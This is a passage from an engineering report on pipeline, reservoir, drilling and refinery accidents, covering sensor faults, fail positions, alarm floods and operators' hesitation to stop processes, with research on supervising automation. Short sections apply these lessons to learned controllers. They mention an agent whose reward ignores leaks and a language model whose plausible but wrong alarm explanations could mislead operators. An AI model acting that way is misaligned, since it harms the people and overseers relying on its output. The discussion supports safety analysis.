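The NTSB's timeline shows that stopping the excess pressure took much longer than detecting it. The utility's monitoring centre in Ohio received high-pressure alarms at 4:04 and 4:05 p.m., and a controller there called the local technicians at 4:06. A resident made the first emergency call at 4:11. Staff at the centre could monitor the pressure but couldn't close valves remotely. Technicians shut down the regulator at about 4:30, around 25 minutes after the first alarm. By then, fires and explosions had spread across three communities. The accident killed one person, sent 22 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings.

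A regulator is a very simple controller, essentially a spring, a diaphragm and a valve. Anyone who knew where the sensing lines were could have predicted its behaviour. The NTSB blamed weak engineering management at Columbia Gas, which planned the work without accounting for the sensing lines, and the system's inadequate protection against overpressure.

### Taum Sauk: level sensors that moved

The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri pumped water up to a reservoir on a mountain when electricity was cheap and let it run down through turbines when demand was high. Its automatic controls were supposed to stop the pumps when the water reached a set level, but before dawn on 14 December 2005, the pumps kept running after the reservoir was full. Water poured over the wall and washed away the embankment beneath it, and more than a billion gallons (about 4 million cubic metres) rushed down the mountain.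 The flood destroyed the home of a state park superintendent, whose family of five survived. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) published its findings in 2006.

The controls calculated the water level from pressure sensors near the bottom of the reservoir:

$$h = z + \frac{P}{\rho g}$$

Here $z$ is the height of the sensor, $P$ is the pressure of the water above it, $\rho$ is the density of water and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The sensors sat inside pipes that ran down the reservoir's lining. Some of the fastenings had come loose and the pipes had bent, which lifted the sensors. The software still used the old value of $z$. If a sensor rose by one metre, it would have one metre less water above it, so the calculated level would be one metre too low.

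The pumps ran for too long but, unlike the gas regulators, did not work harder as the error grew. When a reading is wrong, an automatic system that switches equipment on and off can do as much damage as one that adjusts a valve.

Staff had already seen water coming over the wall in September. The owner, AmerenUE, responded by lowering the level at which the pumps stopped by about 60 centimetres, and put off repairing the pipes. This was a reasonable stopgap for a constant sensor error, but loose pipes can keep bending and increase the error. The reservoir was safe only while the error was smaller than the distance between the stopping level and the top of the wall.

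Separate probes near the top of the wall should have stopped the pumps in an emergency, but FERC found that they were higher than the lowest part of the wall, so water could escape there before it reached them. The reservoir also had no spillway to carry off excess water safely. For almost three months after the first overflow, a repair would have been routine. On the last morning, there were only minutes to correct the problem, and nobody was watching the wall at the remotely operated plant.

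### Why more sensors are only a partial remedy

The IOGP alert about the failed choke sensor recommends at least three back-pressure sensors, with software that compares their readings, identifies the faulty sensor and stops using it. If two sensors read 10 and 18 bar, the software can detect the disagreement but cannot determine which reading is right. A third sensor reading 10 bar lets it take the middle value and ignore the 18.

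On the Mærsk Gallant, three sensors that appear to have belonged to the MPD equipment gave conflicting readings, but this triggered no alarm. Johnsen and colleagues conclude that the system needed a more robust algorithm. Comparing the readings would have been an easy way to notice the fault, since the system already had the necessary data.

Voting also works only if sensors fail independently. The level sensors at Taum Sauk shared the same loose pipes, and the two regulators in Massachusetts shared the same abandoned main, so the readings could agree and still be wrong. A better check uses a different kind of measurement, such as comparing a gauge at the choke with the pressure near the bit. At Taum Sauk, dividing the volume of water pumped by the reservoir's area would have given an estimate of the level that did not depend on the pipes.

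Software that rejects bad data can create a danger by rejecting a true reading that looks impossible. *Significant Influx Taken During Managed Pressure Drilling (MPD) Operations* (Napier-Sewell, 2021) reproduces an IOGP alert about such a case at a deepwater exploration well. The MPD software treated any flow out of the well above 3,000 gallons a minute as a sensor error and replaced it with zero. During a large kick, the flow rose from 1,600 to more than 3,000 gallons a minute within six seconds, so the crew's display showed no flow out of the well.

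The zero reading also disabled the kick alarm, which relied on a trend over 20 seconds. The flow passed the limit in less than a third of that time. The crew saw the back-pressure rising although the choke was fully open. Because the flow appeared to be zero, they first concluded, sensibly, that the choke was blocked. The rig's ordinary flow detector could not reveal the error because the MPD pipework bypassed it. By the time the crew closed the well, it had taken in about 240 barrels (38 cubic metres), which would take a little over five minutes at the 45 barrels a minute they measured.

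Replacing the bad value with the last good one, or with "no data", would have been less misleading than zero, which is a normal reading when the pumps are off. Raising an alarm would have been better still, because a flow that seems too high to be real may be what the crew need to know about.

### Where a valve goes when its controls fail

Engineers have to decide in advance whether a valve that loses power or its control signal will open (fail-open), close (fail-closed) or stay in its last position (fail-as-is). A cooling-water valve usually fails open and a fuel valve fails closed, because for each, one position is clearly safer. An MPD choke has no position that is always safe, as the example of the invented well shows.

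| Choke after the fault | Pumps running steadily | Pumps slowing to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fails open | Pressure stays at 451 bar, inside the window | Pressure falls to 441 bar and a kick can start |
| Fails closed | Pressure rises until a relief valve opens or the rock fractures | Traps pressure in the well, which may be too high or too low |
| Fails as is | Pressure stays roughly where it was | Back-pressure fades as the flow falls |

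Napier-Sewell (2026), in *Lessons Learned*, reproduces an IOGP alert about a crew who discovered during a fault how their chokes were set. They had found two plugged pressure relief valves and planned to close the well to investigate. As they slowed the pumps, a fault in the chokes' electrical system triggered a protective interlock. The operator tried to reset the interlock, but it kept triggering. The crew were losing pressure, so the driller closed the annular preventer. Technicians later found two completely loose fuses in a distribution box.

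The numbers in the alert show how far the pressure fell. The mud had a relative density of 1.69, and the back-pressure was supposed to raise the total at the bottom to the equivalent of 1.96. During the fault, the back-pressure dropped to 56 bar and the total to the equivalent of 1.83. The expected pore pressure was equivalent to 1.89. Each 0.01 of relative density adds 0.000981 bar per metre of depth, so

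$$h \approx \frac{56}{(1.83-1.69)\times 0.0981} \approx 4{,}080\ \text{metres}$$

At that depth, the well needed about 80 bar of back-pressure to match the pore pressure, so it was about 24 bar short. It stayed that way for six or seven minutes, until the crew used the rig's pumps to raise the back-pressure to about 108 bar.

No fluid flowed into the well because the exposed rock was not permeable enough. The crew responded quickly and correctly, but in a permeable layer, the same fault and response could have ended in a kick.

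The company had asked for chokes that would fail as is. The investigation concluded that they were set to fail open. The alert's summary blames the chokes' opening for the loss of pressure, but its log of events describes the interlock holding one choke in place, and a later passage describes the choke as unable to move. One choke may have opened while the other froze. It is also possible that a frozen choke lost much of the pressure by itself. The pressure drop across a choke is roughly

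$$\Delta p \approx c\left(\frac{q}{A}\right)^2$$

where $q$ is the flow through it, $A$ is the size of the opening and $c$ depends on the mud and the valve. If the opening stays the same while the flow halves, the back-pressure falls to a quarter. A choke that fails as is therefore keeps its position but not the pressure, unless everything else stays as it is too.

For this reason, the correct setting might not have prevented the problem during a pump ramp-down. A more complete design would also hold the pumps at their current rate when the choke fails, giving the crew time to decide. That would not always be possible, for example if the same electrical fault stopped the pumps. Failing closed would have been a poor choice on this well because, with the pumps running, the main protection against overpressure would have been the relief valves, two of which were plugged.

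A valve's fail position does not protect against a wrong command from its controller. The alert about the failed back-pressure sensor describes the choke's movement as "fail-open", but the choke appears to have worked normally and obeyed a controller that had a false reading. Setting the choke to "fail as is" would have made no difference, because the equipment registered no loss of power. To guard against this, the software has to recognise that the sensor is bad and treat that as a failure.

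### West Hercules: an emergency disconnection in calm weather

A floating rig that holds its position with thrusters can drift away from the well if they fail. The riser, the wide pipe that connects the rig to the BOP on the sea floor, would then bend and perhaps break. An emergency sequence can close the well and release the riser before it breaks. The rig West Hercules had an extra device that was meant to start this sequence even if communication between the rig and the BOP failed. It was meant to disconnect the riser if the riser's flexible joint bent by more than six degrees, which corresponds to a drift of roughly 30 metres for a straight riser in the 293 metres of water at the site.

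On 16 January 2019, the riser of a rig owned by Seadrill disconnected in the Barents Sea, and the blowout preventer's blind shear ram, the blades that cut the pipe and seal the well, closed automatically. Waves were lifting the rig only 0.4 metres, and it had no reason to disconnect. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Investigation of the incident in well 7132/2-1* (2019) traced the incident to a false signal from a trigger valve that Seadrill personnel had installed incorrectly.

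The crew was lowering drill collars through the BOP at the time. The ram could not cut these thick, heavy pipes, and the string jammed in the half-closed blades. The disconnection sequence takes about 55 seconds, so there was no more time than that to stop it, even if someone had known it had started. The crew learned of it from an odd noise, a movement of the rig and a falling fluid level in a tank.

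Nobody was hurt, and only seawater spilled from the riser. The well had steel casing and a cement plug at the bottom, so no oil or gas could escape. This was partly luck, since the false signal could have come at any time. The plan for the next two sections of the well left no margin for losing the column of fluid in the riser. If the crew had been using mud of relative density 1.20, for instance, replacing it with seawater in 293 metres of riser would have lowered the pressure in the well by about 5 bar. With oil or gas present and the ram jammed on a drill collar, the well could have had neither of its usual barriers.

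The disconnect device acted once, on a false signal, and the action was final, whereas the system on the Mærsk Gallant followed a faulty measurement further and further from its goal. Voting, where two of three triggers must agree before the device acts, would help against random false signals. If the triggers were independent and each had a 1 per cent chance of a false signal, voting would lower the chance of a false disconnection to about 0.03 per cent. It would help much less against bad installation, because the same people would probably have installed all three triggers in the same way.

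The investigators found several earlier opportunities to catch the error. The installers' onboard measurements did not match the supplier's factory test results, and this mismatch should have stopped the work. Seadrill had no written procedure for installing the device, had not trained anybody to use it, and had decided not to involve the supplier. It held its risk meeting about three months earlier, without the supplier or the oil company, Equinor, and nobody went through the conclusions with the installers before they began.

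More importantly for correctability, people at Seadrill did not generally know that a disconnection by this device would close the shear ram even with the BOP's control system in a mode in which the ram should not close. The mode looked like an override but did not prevent closure triggered by this device. Johnsen and colleagues criticise the official investigation for leaving open whether this was a design flaw in the combined system. They argue that the design should have made the connection clear.

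Seadrill's investigators argued that the ram was unlikely to meet something it couldn't cut. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway agreed that the probability was low but said the company had understated how serious the event could have been. The two positions are compatible, but the regulator's is more useful to a designer. Drill collars pass through the BOP every time a crew runs a new drilling assembly, so the problem is foreseeable, and a system that activates the ram without checking for them will eventually do so while one is in the way.

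### How far the mechanism carries over to learned controllers

An AI controller with the same sensors has the same weakness. A reinforcement-learning agent's reward comes from sensor readings or simulated quantities, and simulated readings match the simulated plant unless engineers program a fault. An agent that has never trained with a faulty sensor has had no reason to learn a safe response to one. If a level sensor at Yokkaichi drifted and read too low, an agent that relied on it would probably keep the real level too high, much as the controls at Taum Sauk did.

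Whether a better controller would have prevented these accidents depends on what else it could measure and whether its commands could reach the equipment.

| Accident | Could a learned controller have avoided it? |
|---|---|
| Mærsk Gallant | Perhaps, if it also read the pressure near the bit and had trained with failing sensors |
| Merrimack Valley | Only if it also read the pressure in the new mains |
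| Taum Sauk | Perhaps, if it compared the level with the volume of water pumped |
| MPD electrical fault | No, because no command could have tightened the fuses |
| West Hercules | No, because the disconnect device acted separately |

A neural network can combine many readings, which is an advantage over a PID loop, but this means one bad sensor can affect many valves. A PID loop also fails in a predictable direction. An engineer who knows that the back-pressure sensor has frozen high can work out on paper that the loop will open the choke. A neural network's response to an unfamiliar combination of readings may be too large, too small or in the wrong direction, and usually nobody can tell which without running the network.

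The test is easy to run, though, at least in a simulator. Before connecting a finished policy to a plant, a company could freeze each sensor in turn, shift it up and down, or set it to zero, and record the resulting valve positions. It could then repeat the test with pairs of sensors that share a cable, a pipe or a power supply. This would have exposed all the sensor faults described here, but it would not find every dangerous combination.

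Whether an agent keeps increasing its correction while an error persists depends on how its designers define an action. If the policy outputs a valve position and has no memory, a frozen sensor reading produces the same position every time, so the valve stays there. If the policy outputs a change, such as "open by one step", the same frozen reading can move the valve another step at every decision until it reaches its limit. A fixed limit on the valve's range, set outside the learned policy, guards against both failures.

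Optimisers have a further problem that ordinary setpoint control does not, because they search many settings for the best result. Suppose ten gas rates for a well are equally good, and each measurement of production has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 barrels a day. The highest reading will overstate production by about 15 barrels a day on average. This happens even when every sensor is working normally, because the search tends to pick settings whose readings are too high. Repeating the test at the chosen rate removes most of this overestimate if the errors are random, but not if the meter always reads high at that rate.

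In the three accidents with faulty measurements, an instrument that had worked correctly began giving wrong readings, and an engineer could in principle restore it. A learned controller, however, can have the wrong goal from the start, even if every instrument works. The normal reward of the carbon dioxide storage agent described earlier ignored leaks through the seal, so the agent would have received the same high score even with three perfect sensors and a flawless voting scheme.

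## Accident investigations: failures when people had to take over

When automatic control fails or reaches its limits, the outcome depends on the people on shift. In each of the five accidents described here, at least one of the three conditions for correction (noticing the problem, having the authority and means to act, and having enough time) was not met. None of the accidents involved AI. In several, people were already running much of the equipment by hand, so the accidents are better evidence about how operators handle an upset than about how they take over from software.

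### Not noticing: Texas City and Marshall

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit after maintenance. From about 9:50 a.m. they pumped liquid hydrocarbons into a tower 52 metres tall, while the outlet valve at the bottom stayed closed for about three hours. At 1:04 p.m., according to the US Chemical Safety Board's original investigation, the control room display showed a level of 2.4 metres and falling. The real level was about 48 metres. The tower overflowed at 1:14, and about six minutes later a vapour cloud exploded, killing 15 workers and injuring 180 other people.

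The level instrument covered only the bottom few metres of the tower. It measured how strongly the liquid buoyed up a submerged weight, so once liquid covered the weight, the reading depended only on density:

$$\text{reading} \approx 100\% \times \frac{\rho_{\text{actual}}}{\rho_{\text{calibrated}}}$$

As the liquid warmed up and became less dense, the reading fell while the tower kept filling.

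CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) compares this accident with a later one at another BP refinery. It notes that the level instrument was calibrated for the wrong density. A high-level alarm stayed on throughout the start-up, but operators were used to this because they often filled the tower beyond the instrument's range. The alarm on the drum that received the overflow never sounded. The operators also had no display comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out. As at Taum Sauk, that simple comparison would have revealed the problem without the level instrument.

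When an oil pipeline burst at Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, the control room in Edmonton, Canada, did have software that made this comparison. It raised the alarm within minutes, but the staff explained the alarm away. NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) describes how three shifts misread the signs of the rupture for 17 hours.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
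| 25 July, 5:58 p.m. | The pipe bursts in the last minute of a planned shutdown, and alarms begin |
| 6:05 p.m. | An analyst attributes the alarms to a bubble in the pipe |
| 8:00 to 8:30 p.m. | A new shift takes over |
| 9:25 p.m. | A resident reports a strong smell to the emergency services |
| 26 July, 4:04 a.m. | The operator restarts the line, and more alarms follow from 4:12 |
| 5:03 a.m. | The operator stops the line |
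| 7:20 to 7:52 a.m. | The operator runs the line a second time |
| 11:17 a.m. | A gas company worker phones to report oil in a creek |
| 11:18 a.m. | Enbridge closes valves on both sides of the break |

The software rests on a volume balance:

$$V_{\text{in}}-V_{\text{out}}=\Delta V_{\text{line}}+V_{\text{leak}}$$

Oil that enters a pipeline and does not come out has either filled empty space in the line or leaked. The analyst believed it was filling space created by column separation, in which a bubble of vapour forms in the pipe, usually where the ground rises or falls. This was a reasonable first guess after a shutdown, although the land around Marshall is fairly flat. The alarm then cleared by itself because the oil had stopped flowing, and two operators told the NTSB that they stopped worrying at that point. The next operator heard nothing about the alarms. They had also disappeared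 from the screens by the time the new shift arrived, according to Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*.

Pumping eventually fills a bubble in the line and the pressure rises, but a leak never fills, so Enbridge required operators to stop pumping if the pressure had not recovered within 10 minutes. The first restart lasted 59 minutes. A colleague had pointed the shift lead to a draft procedure that allowed more time, and the shift lead estimated that filling the bubble would take about 20 minutes. The pressure leaving the Marshall pumping station, about a kilometre upstream of the break, never rose above 3 pounds per square inch (0.2 bar). When the operator stopped, oil was entering the line at 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,000 gallons since the restart began. The operator told a colleague that the line had either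 drained or was leaking.

Before the second restart, a shift lead asked the analyst whether the alarm was valid. The analyst said it was false because the software was unreliable when there was a bubble in the line. This reasoning was circular, because it assumed there was a bubble in order to dismiss the alarm, which was the staff's best evidence that there wasn't one.

The NTSB found that the operators had full authority to stop the flow without fear of punishment, but they deferred to the analyst, whose job was only to judge whether alarms were valid. Enbridge had trained its operators only individually. An operator on the third shift looked back through the data, found the sudden pressure drop from the evening before and reported it. A regional manager was not convinced, partly because apparently nobody had phoned about a smell, but residents had been phoning the local emergency number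 since the previous evening.

The two restarts released 81 per cent of the 843,000 gallons (3,200 cubic metres) that escaped. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil. A language model that explains alarms to operators could play the same role as the analyst, producing a plausible explanation that nobody on the shift feels qualified to dispute.

### The Deepwater Horizon: late recognition and a late disconnection

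The crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon also had an explanation for a warning sign. While preparing to leave the Macondo well on the evening of 20 April 2010, they lowered the pressure inside it to test the cement at the bottom. Pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero, but it kept building up. According to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, the crew attributed this to a "bladder effect" of the heavy mud above and accepted the test just before 8 p.m.

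They then continued replacing the mud with lighter seawater, and oil and gas began to flow into the well at about 8:50. Between 9:08 and 9:14 the crew stopped the pumps for another check. The drill pipe pressure rose by about 250 pounds per square inch (17 bar), although it should have held steady with the pumps off. This was clear evidence of a kick, but nobody acted on it. At about 9:30 the crew stopped the pumps again to look into odd pressure readings. They started to close the BOP only after mud reached the rig floor at about 9:40.

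By then gas was in the riser, above the BOP, so no valve on the sea floor could hold it back. The crew also sent the flow to a separator that vented gas above the rig, although they could have piped it overboard. The gas exploded at 9:49.

Like the West Hercules, the rig had an emergency sequence for sealing the well and disconnecting. The crew triggered it about seven minutes after the explosion. The subsea supervisor testified that the captain had at first told him not to. The US Coast Guard criticised the rig's division of command between the captain and an installation manager, which may have left it unclear who could give the order. The disconnection failed, probably because the explosion had damaged the cables to the BOP. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that a backup system probably closed the shear blades that night, but the pipe had buckled and the blades did not seal the well.

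The crew lost their means of stopping the flow because they noticed it late. Disconnecting earlier would not have removed the gas already in the riser. But the disconnection sequence takes about a minute, and nine minutes passed between mud reaching the rig floor and the explosion, so the crew could probably have cut off the gas coming from below.

### Toledo: an alarm flood and the wrong remedy

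The fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, on 20 September 2022 followed a day of connected upsets. That morning, an operator outside warned by radio that "somebody needs to make a call out here ASAP". About 25 minutes later, vibration from a relief valve broke a small pipe. Staff shut down the damaged unit but kept the crude oil unit running, although it now had fewer places to send its naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to petrol. The crude unit was unstable for most of the day.

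| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:56 p.m. | The night shift removes all light crude oil from the feed, which sets off another upset |
| 5:41 p.m. | A control room operator opens a valve to empty an overfull naphtha drum into a tower |
| 6:10 p.m. | The tower has overflowed into a drum meant for fuel gas, and a high-level alarm sounds |
| About 6:16 p.m. | The control room sends operators to drain the gas drum |
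| 6:20 p.m. | Black smoke shows that naphtha has reached a furnace |
| 6:27 p.m. | The refinery coordinator orders a full shutdown |
| About 6:39 p.m. | Two operators are releasing liquid from the drum onto the ground |
| 6:46 p.m. | The vapour ignites |
| 7:04 p.m. | A control room operator closes the valve opened at 5:41 |

The fire killed the two operators at the drum. They had instructions to drain it as fast as they could and may have thought, as other staff did, that it held mostly water. The refinery had no procedure for a high liquid level in this drum. The drum's closed drain could remove only about half of what was flowing in, so the crew could not have emptied it safely unless someone closed the upstream valve.

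One of the drum's level gauges had the same weakness as the instrument at Texas City. It was calibrated for a liquid about as dense as water, but naphtha is only about 0.72 times as dense. The formula above therefore gives a reading of about 72 per cent for a full gauge, and the actual reading levelled off at 67 per cent. When the operators opened a small valve on this gauge to release liquid, the reading dropped to zero, which made it look as if the drum was emptying.

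An alarm flood obscured the other clues in the control room. One person can handle about 10 alarms in 10 minutes, and industry guidance defines anything above that as a flood. Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m. the console produced 3,712 alarms, or about one every 12 seconds. In the seven minutes after the drum's high-level alarm, the same staff faced 55 nearly simultaneous demands, of which one operator handling one a minute would have left 48 waiting.

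The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes was for high flow from the overflowing section of the plant to the gas drum. It indicated the source of the problem and once sounded 22 times in a minute, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. An operator had also temporarily hidden the tower's two high-level alarms. The night shift did not know that the day shift had closed a valve on the tower's outlet, so the tower filled faster than they would have expected.

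Engineers can reduce a flood of alarms by stopping them from repeating or by suppressing those that follow automatically from a shutdown. These measures would have helped only partly at Toledo, where the 765 alarms in those 75 minutes came from 203 sources. If each source had sounded only once, the operators would still have faced 27 alarms every 10 minutes, almost three times the limit.

Monthly averages also hide alarm floods. A widely used standard recommends that a console spend less than about 1 per cent of the time in a flood. That allows 7.2 hours in a 30-day month, which could all fall on one shift. CSB recommended that the refinery also look at individual floods. According to CSB, the refinery's new owner now measures floods daily as well as monthly, and reviews cases where a console exceeds a set number of alarms in 10 minutes.

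The refinery's rules gave every employee the right to stop unsafe work, and some operators said they had used it before, so a lack of written authority was not the main problem. But one control room operator saw the evening's events as a "normal upset" and thought the team could recover. CSB points out that stopping work in the middle of an upset requires one person to disagree with a group under stress. It therefore recommended automatic protection against overfilling, which would add automation of a simple, predictable kind. In 2016 a design team had considered an interlock to close the naphtha valve when the tower's level was high, but decided it was not needed.

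### The Deepsea Bollsta: too little time to close the well

On 23 September 2025, a crew on the rig Deepsea Bollsta was permanently closing an old well for Equinor at the Troll field in the North Sea. The job required cutting the casing, the steel pipe that lines the well, about 160 metres below the blowout preventer (BOP) on the seabed. Gas from the reservoir had collected behind the casing. Equinor had checked for gas with a logging tool, but the technicians calibrated it at a depth where they wrongly assumed there was liquid behind the steel. The results appeared to rule out gas, so the crew made the cut with the BOP open.

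According to Havtil's reconstruction, the crew felt the rig move at about 03:58, a sign that the cut was complete. At around 03:58:10, liquid burst into the room where screens separate rock from the returning mud. At 03:58:17 the crew activated the diverter, which pipes gas overboard. The first automatic gas alarm came three seconds later, and at 03:58:30 the rig's safety system began to disconnect possible sources of ignition. The crew gave the command to close the BOP's annular preventer at 03:58:33. The rig's clocks did not agree perfectly, but the crew seem to have reacted at least as fast as the gas detectors, even though alarm noise made it hard for them to hear each other.

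Equinor found that the BOP closed within 71 seconds, according to JPT's *Equinor Releases Findings on 'Red 1' Well Control Event at Troll Field*, which does not say when the 71 seconds began. Havtil reports a normal closing time of about 45 seconds, which would mean the BOP sealed the well at 03:59:18. The flow reached the rig about 71 seconds before that, at around 03:58:07.

A faster crew could not have prevented the release. Even if somebody had pressed the button at the moment of the cut, gas rising faster than 3.6 metres a second would have covered the 160 metres and passed the BOP before it closed. In the earlier inequality, $t_{\text{act}}$ alone exceeded $t_{\text{harm}}$. About 930 kilograms of gas escaped with 114 people on board. The gas did not ignite, and one person had minor injuries.

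Equinor said all safety barriers had worked as intended. The regulator, Havtil, concluded that the crew had made the cut without any working barrier in the well, because the liquid was too light to hold back the pressure and the BOP could not close in time. The gas detectors, the diverter and the BOP limited the consequences, but Havtil's conclusion is more relevant to prevention. Havtil also thought gas might have entered a room whose electrical equipment stayed on, while Equinor considered ignition unlikely.

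Equinor now requires crews to close the BOP when they make shallow cuts or pull casing, however fast it can close, as Offshore Engineer's *Equinor Implements New BOP Rule After Deepsea Bollsta Gas Incident* reports. The previous rule already required this when there was a risk of oil or gas and too little time to react, but staff had taken the clean log to mean there was no such risk. The new rule doesn't depend on that judgement, but crews need extra equipment to turn the cutting tool through a closed BOP. Havtil separately ordered Equinor to review, by 17 September 2026, how it manages risk in such operations.

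This approach suits any controller that acts faster than people can respond, because the protection has to be in place before the action starts.

### Why people hesitate to stop

In four of the five accidents, people had a way of stopping the process that would have worked if they had used it earlier.

| Accident | Available stop | When people used it | Main condition that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
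| Texas City | Stopping the feed to the tower | Too late to prevent the overflow | Noticing |
| Marshall | Keeping the pumps off and closing the valves near the break | They restarted the pumps twice and closed the valves after 17 hours | Noticing, then authority in practice |
| Deepwater Horizon | Closing the BOP; disconnecting the rig | About 50 minutes after the flow began; about 7 minutes after the explosion | Noticing, then means |
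| Toledo | Closing the naphtha valve | 83 minutes after opening it, and 18 minutes after the fire began | Noticing |
| Deepsea Bollsta | Closing the BOP | Within seconds, but it could not close in time | Time |

Stopping is worthwhile when

$$p\,H > C$$

where $p$ is the probability that the danger is real, $H$ is the harm that stopping would prevent and $C$ is the cost of stopping. Enbridge's figures allow a rough estimate for Marshall. The company lost $13.2 million in revenue from the accident, and the line was out of service for about two months, so a day's delay cost around $220,000. It put the cost of the clean-up at $767 million. If leaving the line off that morning would have saved half of that sum, another day's delay was worth it at any probability of a leak above about 1 in 1,700.

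The estimate leaves out the cost to customers waiting for oil, and nobody in the control room knew how expensive the spill would be. But the staff seem to have asked whether a leak was the most likely explanation, which is far too high a threshold for keeping the line off. The operator who thought it was "one of the two" already had more than enough reason to do so.

Stopping a process causes certain and immediate losses, while the harm from continuing is only possible, and the person who stops a healthy process may have to justify it afterwards. At Toledo, the coordinator knew that cutting off the fuel gas would shut down the whole refinery. He described it as "a very easy decision", but by then naphtha was already burning in the furnaces. At Yokkaichi, operators had a working way to stop the AI but phoned to ask permission first. Managers could make the decision easier by setting the conditions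 for stopping in advance, as Enbridge had done with its 10-minute rule. They would also have to enforce the rule when somebody offers a good reason to extend it.

Shutting down only part of a plant can create new problems. The emergency shutdown at Toledo that morning contained one leak but disrupted the units that were still running. The CSB concluded that staff should have also shut down the crude unit or put it into circulation, which keeps the oil moving round the unit. A plan for stopping a controller therefore has to cover connected equipment too.

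### The rescues that investigations miss

These accidents do not show how often people fail. Suppose operators face $N$ dangerous upsets and rescue a fraction $r$ of them. Investigators see mainly the remaining accidents:

$$\text{accidents}=N(1-r)$$

Five accidents could result from 10 upsets if operators recovered from half of them, or from 5,000 if they recovered from 99.9 per cent. The accident investigations would look the same in both cases. Researchers who stage failures in a laboratory know how many there were, but hardly anybody in industry counts upsets.

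Some successful human takeovers are also on record. On the Mærsk Gallant, the driller closed the well after an automatic choke opened because of a false reading. When loose fuses disabled the chokes on another rig, the crew sealed the well and restored the pressure with the rig's pumps. In both cases, the automatic system had made the situation worse or could no longer control it, but people had other instruments to check and several minutes to act.

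Toledo's alarm records are further evidence that operators usually cope with alarm floods. The console was in a flood for about 98 hours in July 2022, or 13 per cent of the time, while the refinery was starting up after maintenance, and for about 29 hours in August. The operators got through both months without a disaster on the scale of September's. Alarms are easier to expect during a planned start-up than during an upset, so the comparison is not exact, but a flood does not make an accident inevitable.

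The best-documented successful intervention by operators happened at the same drum in November 2019. After a loss of steam, an operator opened the same valve to relieve the naphtha drum, and the liquid overflowed along the same route. That time, operators found the cause and closed the valve, or at least reduced the flow, before any naphtha reached the furnaces. CSB describes the event in detail because two people died there three years later. BP's 2019 investigation led to repairs to the equipment that had frozen and plugged, but not to an automatic way of stopping the overflow.

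## Experiments on people supervising automation

Researchers using a simulator decide when something fails, so they can count the recoveries that accident investigations miss. Many of their experiments test an argument about process plants from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that automation takes over the easy work, leaves people with the rare hard cases, and removes the practice they need to handle them. On average the experiments support her, but most used students doing short tasks, and licensed nuclear crews have produced a different result.

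### Why watching can be harder than doing

Designers automate what they know how to automate, which is mostly the predictable part of a job. The operator then has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. An expert who has only watched the process for several years may have become a novice again, and will find it hard to tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from their own clumsy corrections. Someone who takes over suddenly also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one.

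Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour, so plants rely on alarms. But a controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank develops a leak, and its controller opens the inlet valve further to hold the level at 60 per cent. The level stays there while the valve moves from 40 per cent open to fully open. The level then starts to drop, and the operator takes over a tank whose inlet valve cannot open any further.

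When a computer weighs more variables than a person can, nobody can check its decisions in real time, and people can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The operators at Yokkaichi were in this position when the agent made valve moves they had not thought of. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated plants, which rarely need a person to step in, may have to spend the most on training.

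Her paper argues from earlier research, some of which had mixed results. She cites Ephrath and Young, who found that people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator.

### Eighteen experiments on the degree of automation

Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people an expert system to help with a navigation task and then made it fail. People with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening and what would happen next, took longer to decide after the failure. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought people lost awareness mainly because they had shifted from actively working out answers to passively receiving them.

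A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise and defend it. (DOA stands for degree of automation, and the lumberjack effect is the idea that taller trees fall harder.) They ranked the levels of automation in each experiment and calculated how consistently each outcome rose or fell with that ranking. Leaving ties aside, their measure, Kendall's τ, is

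$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of levels in which the more automated one scored higher, and $D$ is the number in which it scored lower. It runs from −1 to 1.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
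| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

More automation therefore went with better routine performance and worse performance after a failure. But τ measures how consistent an effect is, not how large. An experiment with two levels and one significant difference scores 1 or −1, whether that difference was two seconds or two minutes. The last three results also depend on one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values, leaving only the routine result below the usual threshold of 0.05.

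Results differ sharply between experiments. The awareness score was −0.84 in Endsley and Kiris's experiment and +0.60 in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), which tested 30 people on a different control task. However, those people also reported more work at the higher levels of automation. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

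### Licensed nuclear crews

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions on licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand and with three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Their awareness rose with more automation, but the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

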